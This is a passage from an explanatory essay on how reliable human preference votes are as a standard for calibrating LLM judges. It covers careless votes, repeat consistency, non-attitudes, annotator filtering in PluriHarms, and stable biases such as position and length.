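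*Style Over Substance* argues for expert annotators because crowdworkers miss errors. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer responses that are bad for them, citing participants who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence of harm. Experts have a strong claim to set the standard where a mistake could injure someone, as in dietetics or mental health. They have little special authority over an answer's use of headings or its length, which is the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. On ordinary chat requests, experts are therefore a better standard for checking facts than for predicting preferences.

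An evaluator can use different targets for different requests, as long as they state which population each probability refers to. The usual question to a judge, "What share of people would prefer B?", doesn't specify a population.

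## Do panel votes express stable preferences?

Some panel votes express stable preferences and others don't, but few studies have asked people to vote on the same pair of responses twice. In one small test from 2026, people preferred the same response both times in 68% of comparisons. Careless votes make a panel look more divided than the population is, while votes that change because people are undecided don't have this effect. Repeating a question can't show which of these reasons caused a vote to change.

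### What careless votes do to a calibration test

Suppose each voter accidentally picks the response they don't prefer with probability e. If the population preference for response B is p*, the expected vote share for B is

(1 − e)p* + e(1 − p*) = e + (1 − 2e)p*

With e = 0.1, a population preference of 0.9 becomes a vote share of 0.82.

| Population preference | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
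|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, e = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Vote share, e = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Vote share, e = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

A judge that correctly states 0.9 then looks overconfident by 0.08. Rescaling the judge's probabilities to fit the votes will change its 0.9 to 0.82, an error caused by the careless votes. Training the judge on the votes has the same effect. Careless votes also make small panels less reliable, since a majority of three would pick B 91% of the time instead of 97%.

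Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similar model in *How Humans Help LLMs*. An annotator considers a fraction η of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Random picks match the annotator's preference half the time, so e = (1 − η)/2. For example, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs has e = 0.1. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. These rates may include real differences in taste, because most pairs have no correct label to compare a vote with.

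An evaluator who knew e could recover the population preference from the vote share v:

p* = (v − e) / (1 − 2e)

Estimating e is difficult. If the evaluator assumes e is 0.15 when it is actually 0.1, the correction turns a vote share of 0.82 into 0.96 instead of 0.90.

### How often people repeat their votes

The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chat models to use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The rate for the other 46 comparisons was 74%. With only 29 cases, the 95% interval for the weak preferences is about 41% to 74%, so they may have been no more repeatable than coin flips. Some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

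The researchers then tested their models only on pairs in which people had rated one response "much better". This gives cleaner labels, but it removes many of the pairs on which a calibrated judge should answer close to 0.5.

If everyone had a fixed preference and all the changes were accidents, the repeat rate would be (1 − e)² + e², where e is the chance that someone accidentally votes against their preference. A repeat rate of 68% would then mean that e = 0.2, and a vote share of 0.74 would correspond to a population preference of 0.90. If instead people voted carefully and their preferences varied, the vote share of 0.74 would need no correction. A judge that stated 0.90 would be right in the first case and overconfident by 0.16 in the second.

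### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

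- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change with the context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or the person's handling of it, such as misreading the scale.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's own values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

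One proposal uses four consistency tests: repeating the same item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to different items about the same value. When people vote on the same pair of responses again, consistency is the fraction of identical choices, which is about 0.5 for someone who guesses.

The study used ratings of single responses, not votes on pairs. It found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had rated responses to nearly identical prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 cases (20%), but only 65 of those involved the same prompt and the same response. In the others, the person may have liked one response better.

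The researchers classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example of what the person rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
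| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

These counts can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings. They also considered the content when choosing a category. Their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes is therefore partly a result of the method.

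In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. One researcher judged three of seven pairs of similar prompts to be equivalent in meaning. On those three pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts also differed, at 80 and 65. In the other two pairs, the averages were almost equal, so individual differences largely cancelled out. Annotators may have seen real differences between prompts that the researcher considered equivalent.

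These rates don't carry over directly to pair votes. Someone comparing two responses side by side doesn't have to remember what a score of 60 meant last week. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which comparisons gave more reliable labels than rating scales. The two methods can even favour different responses, since psychologists have found that people sometimes choose one option but give the other a higher rating.

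### Whose votes does filtering remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They measured inconsistency differently, without repeating items. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly.

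The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The researchers classified prompts by simulating panels of five, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Removing a random half would probably change some close verdicts too, so testing that would help to show how many changes are due to inconsistency.

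A high ratio can also come from careful judgement. Suppose Ana rates every prompt about privacy 80, while Ben rates the intrusive ones 80 and the harmless ones 10. Ben has the higher ratio and the lower average, although he may give the same ratings every time. PluriHarms includes nearly harmless prompts, such as a question about where the chief executive of Goldman Sachs went to college, with an average rating of 6 out of 100. Raters like Ben could explain at least part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards permissive judgements.

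Filtering by this ratio may therefore remove people with unusual but real views. Age, ethnicity, politics and other recorded traits hardly predicted the ratio, so a filtered panel could have much the same demographic mix but different opinions. Reweighting by demographic group wouldn't restore the lost opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models trained on the data.

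Repeating identical pairs is a fairer test, because someone with an unusual but firm taste will vote the same way twice. It still penalises people who find the two responses about equally good. If an evaluator removes everyone who changes their vote, the remaining panel will look more decided than the population.

### Preferences that vary with context

A preference doesn't have to be fixed for a judge to predict it. Someone who chooses B on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for B, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. The vote share is also the same whether individuals waver or differ from one another:

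| | Vote share for B | Two different people agree | One person repeats their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses B 75% of the time | 0.75 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 75% of people always choose B | 0.75 | 62.5% | 100% |

A judge that gives B a probability of 0.75 forecasts the vote share correctly in both populations. The difference between the populations matters to a developer who wants to personalise responses, because only the people with fixed preferences have individual tastes to learn.

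Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the probability of someone choosing response B doesn't show whether they weakly prefer it, are guessing, or are reacting to something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. Suppose people choose B 85% of the time when it comes second and 65% when it comes first. If the order is random, B's vote share is 75%, and a judge can predict it accurately. But a chat user normally sees only one response, so neither order matches their situation.

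The panel's circumstances also have to resemble those of the people whose preferences the judge is supposed to predict. In the kettle example, a paid voter might skim both responses and choose the more thorough one, while someone with a scaled kettle might prefer the one that is quicker to follow. Both preferences are real, but a vote share from paid voters predicts only what paid voters prefer.

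### Asking panellists for probabilities

Evaluators could ask each person for a probability instead of a vote, since a vote for B doesn't show whether the person thinks the chance that B is better is 0.55 or 0.95. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, tried this for whole systems. Ninety crowdworkers read stories by four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and by human writers, then stated the chance that one writer was better than another. The average probabilities matched all five results that the researchers expected from the models' sizes and earlier work, while average ratings from 1 to 5 matched only two.

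In another experiment, 60 people compared images that OpenAI's DALL-E had made from ordinary prompts with images it had made from the same prompts with the words scrambled. Each person stated both the chance that system X was better than Y and the chance that Y was better than X. These should add up to 1, but before filtering they often did not. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 1.1 on any of four comparisons, as well as non-native English speakers and people who had submitted more than once, which left 29 people. In the story experiment, the last two rules had removed only 10% of participants, so the probabilities probably account for most of the 31 exclusions here.

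The excluded people were more willing to give the better system a chance above 50% than to give the worse one a chance below 50%, although the two are equivalent. Suppose someone answers 0.7 for X over Y and 0.6 for Y over X. An evaluator who asks only the first question records 0.7 for X, while one who asks only the second infers 0.4. Averaging the two gives 0.55 and reduces the effect of how the question is asked, much as averaging over both response orders reduces position bias in a model judge.

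The filter catches only sums that are too high, so answers of 0.3 and 0.3 would pass. After filtering, the answers were closer to symmetrical and the preference for the unscrambled prompts was stronger. But filtering also selects people who are comfortable with probabilities, and their preferences may differ from those of the people it removes.

People also stated how confident they were that one system was better, rather than how often they or others would prefer it. They were surprisingly certain after seeing only one image from each system. A panellist's stated confidence of 0.7, like a judge's, therefore needs testing against votes before anyone treats it as a forecast.

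For most panels, votes are therefore safer, because the average vote is a probability even if no voter understands probability. Chang and colleagues recorded the strength of a preference more simply, by asking annotators to choose a side and then say whether the choice was a guess, a leaning or certain. An evaluator could measure how reliable each of these answers was by repeating some of the pairs.

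### Checks that a panel can run

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of the pairs each person judges, with at least 20 other pairs in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. A longer gap is better because people who remember their first answer may give it again.

Liu and colleagues give the expected repeat rate as

P(same vote twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the fraction of pairs that the person considers carefully, and a careful person changes their vote with probability δ/2. A repeat rate of 90% could come from someone who guesses on a fifth of pairs and never changes a careful vote (η = 0.8, δ = 0), or from someone who is always careful but changes their vote on 10% of pairs (η = 1, δ = 0.2). The formula depends only on the product η(1 − δ), so no number of repeats can distinguish careless voting from changes in careful votes.

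Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for careful annotators. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* casts some doubt on this, because it implies that η(1 − δ) = 0.36. Even if every participant had been completely careful, they would have changed their votes on 32% of pairs.

Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who always guesses, but not someone who guesses occasionally. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful person gives the same vote again 95% of the time, and a person who guesses on a fifth of pairs does so 86% of the time. Distinguishing them reliably takes about 65 repeats. But a calibration test needs only the panel's average, which 100 people with 20 repeats each would give to within about two percentage points.

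Showing a repeated pair in reverse order exposes annotators who always click the first response. They would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order after a substantial delay and found that annotators remained highly consistent. However, they were rating how similar two responses were, and those ratings may be more stable than preferences.

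Suppose 20% of people have no preference and 90% of the others prefer B. If everyone has to choose, B's expected vote share is 0.82, the same as with careless voters. A tie option lets the evaluator report both percentages, but only if people use it, and crowdworkers sometimes avoid neutral answers.

Researchers can test whether panellists are diligent by including questions with a known answer or pairs of identical responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Passing such a test shows that someone read the text, but they may still have no preference between the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among people who pass.

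An expert can vote on some of the same pairs to check whether an annotator is careful, but this works poorly on contested pairs. If 60% of experts and 60% of annotators prefer B, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a guesser 50%. Telling them apart would take about 4,900 pairs. If 90% of each group preferred B, the agreement rates would be 82% and 50%, and about 17 pairs would be enough. Liu and colleagues estimated that three of four real preference datasets would require between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, even if the checker knew the true preference probabilities. The fourth, where most preferences were clear, would require far fewer.

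An evaluator can also measure split-half reliability by dividing the votes at random and comparing the two halves. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on the placement of advertisements in chat responses, reports a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. This shows that the overall preferences are reproducible, but individual votes could still be noisy. If everyone voted carelessly 20% of the time, both halves of a large panel would show the same distorted vote share.

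### Errors that people repeat

Some distortions are stable, so people pass every repeat test while their votes remain misleading.

| Source of the error | Repeat in the same order | Repeat in swapped order | A better way to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | inconsistent | inconsistent | questions with known answers |
| Always choosing the first response | consistent | inconsistent | comparing votes by position |
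| Forced choice without a preference | inconsistent | inconsistent | a tie option |
| Different readings of "helpful" | consistent | consistent | interviews or more specific questions |
| Missed factual errors | mostly consistent | mostly consistent | fact-checking |
| Shared taste for length | consistent | consistent | versions of different lengths |

Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could vote consistently, but the panel's vote share would combine answers to three different questions. A clearer instruction might change that share more than extra votes would.

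A shared taste for length is harder to classify as an error. People who prefer the longer kettle response would choose it again next week, whatever their reason. Some prefer it because it warns against mixing vinegar with bleach, which is a good reason. Others may assume, without checking, that a longer answer is more thorough.

Researchers can test whether length affects panel votes by changing it while keeping the content as similar as possible. In a story experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cut human-written stories to no more than the length of the longest machine-written one, so that readers couldn't use length as a sign of quality. Cutting a response can remove something people value, so a change in the votes doesn't prove that the original preference was superficial. But without such a test, a judge that had learned the panel's preference for longer responses would look well calibrated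 against that panel, whether or not those responses were better.
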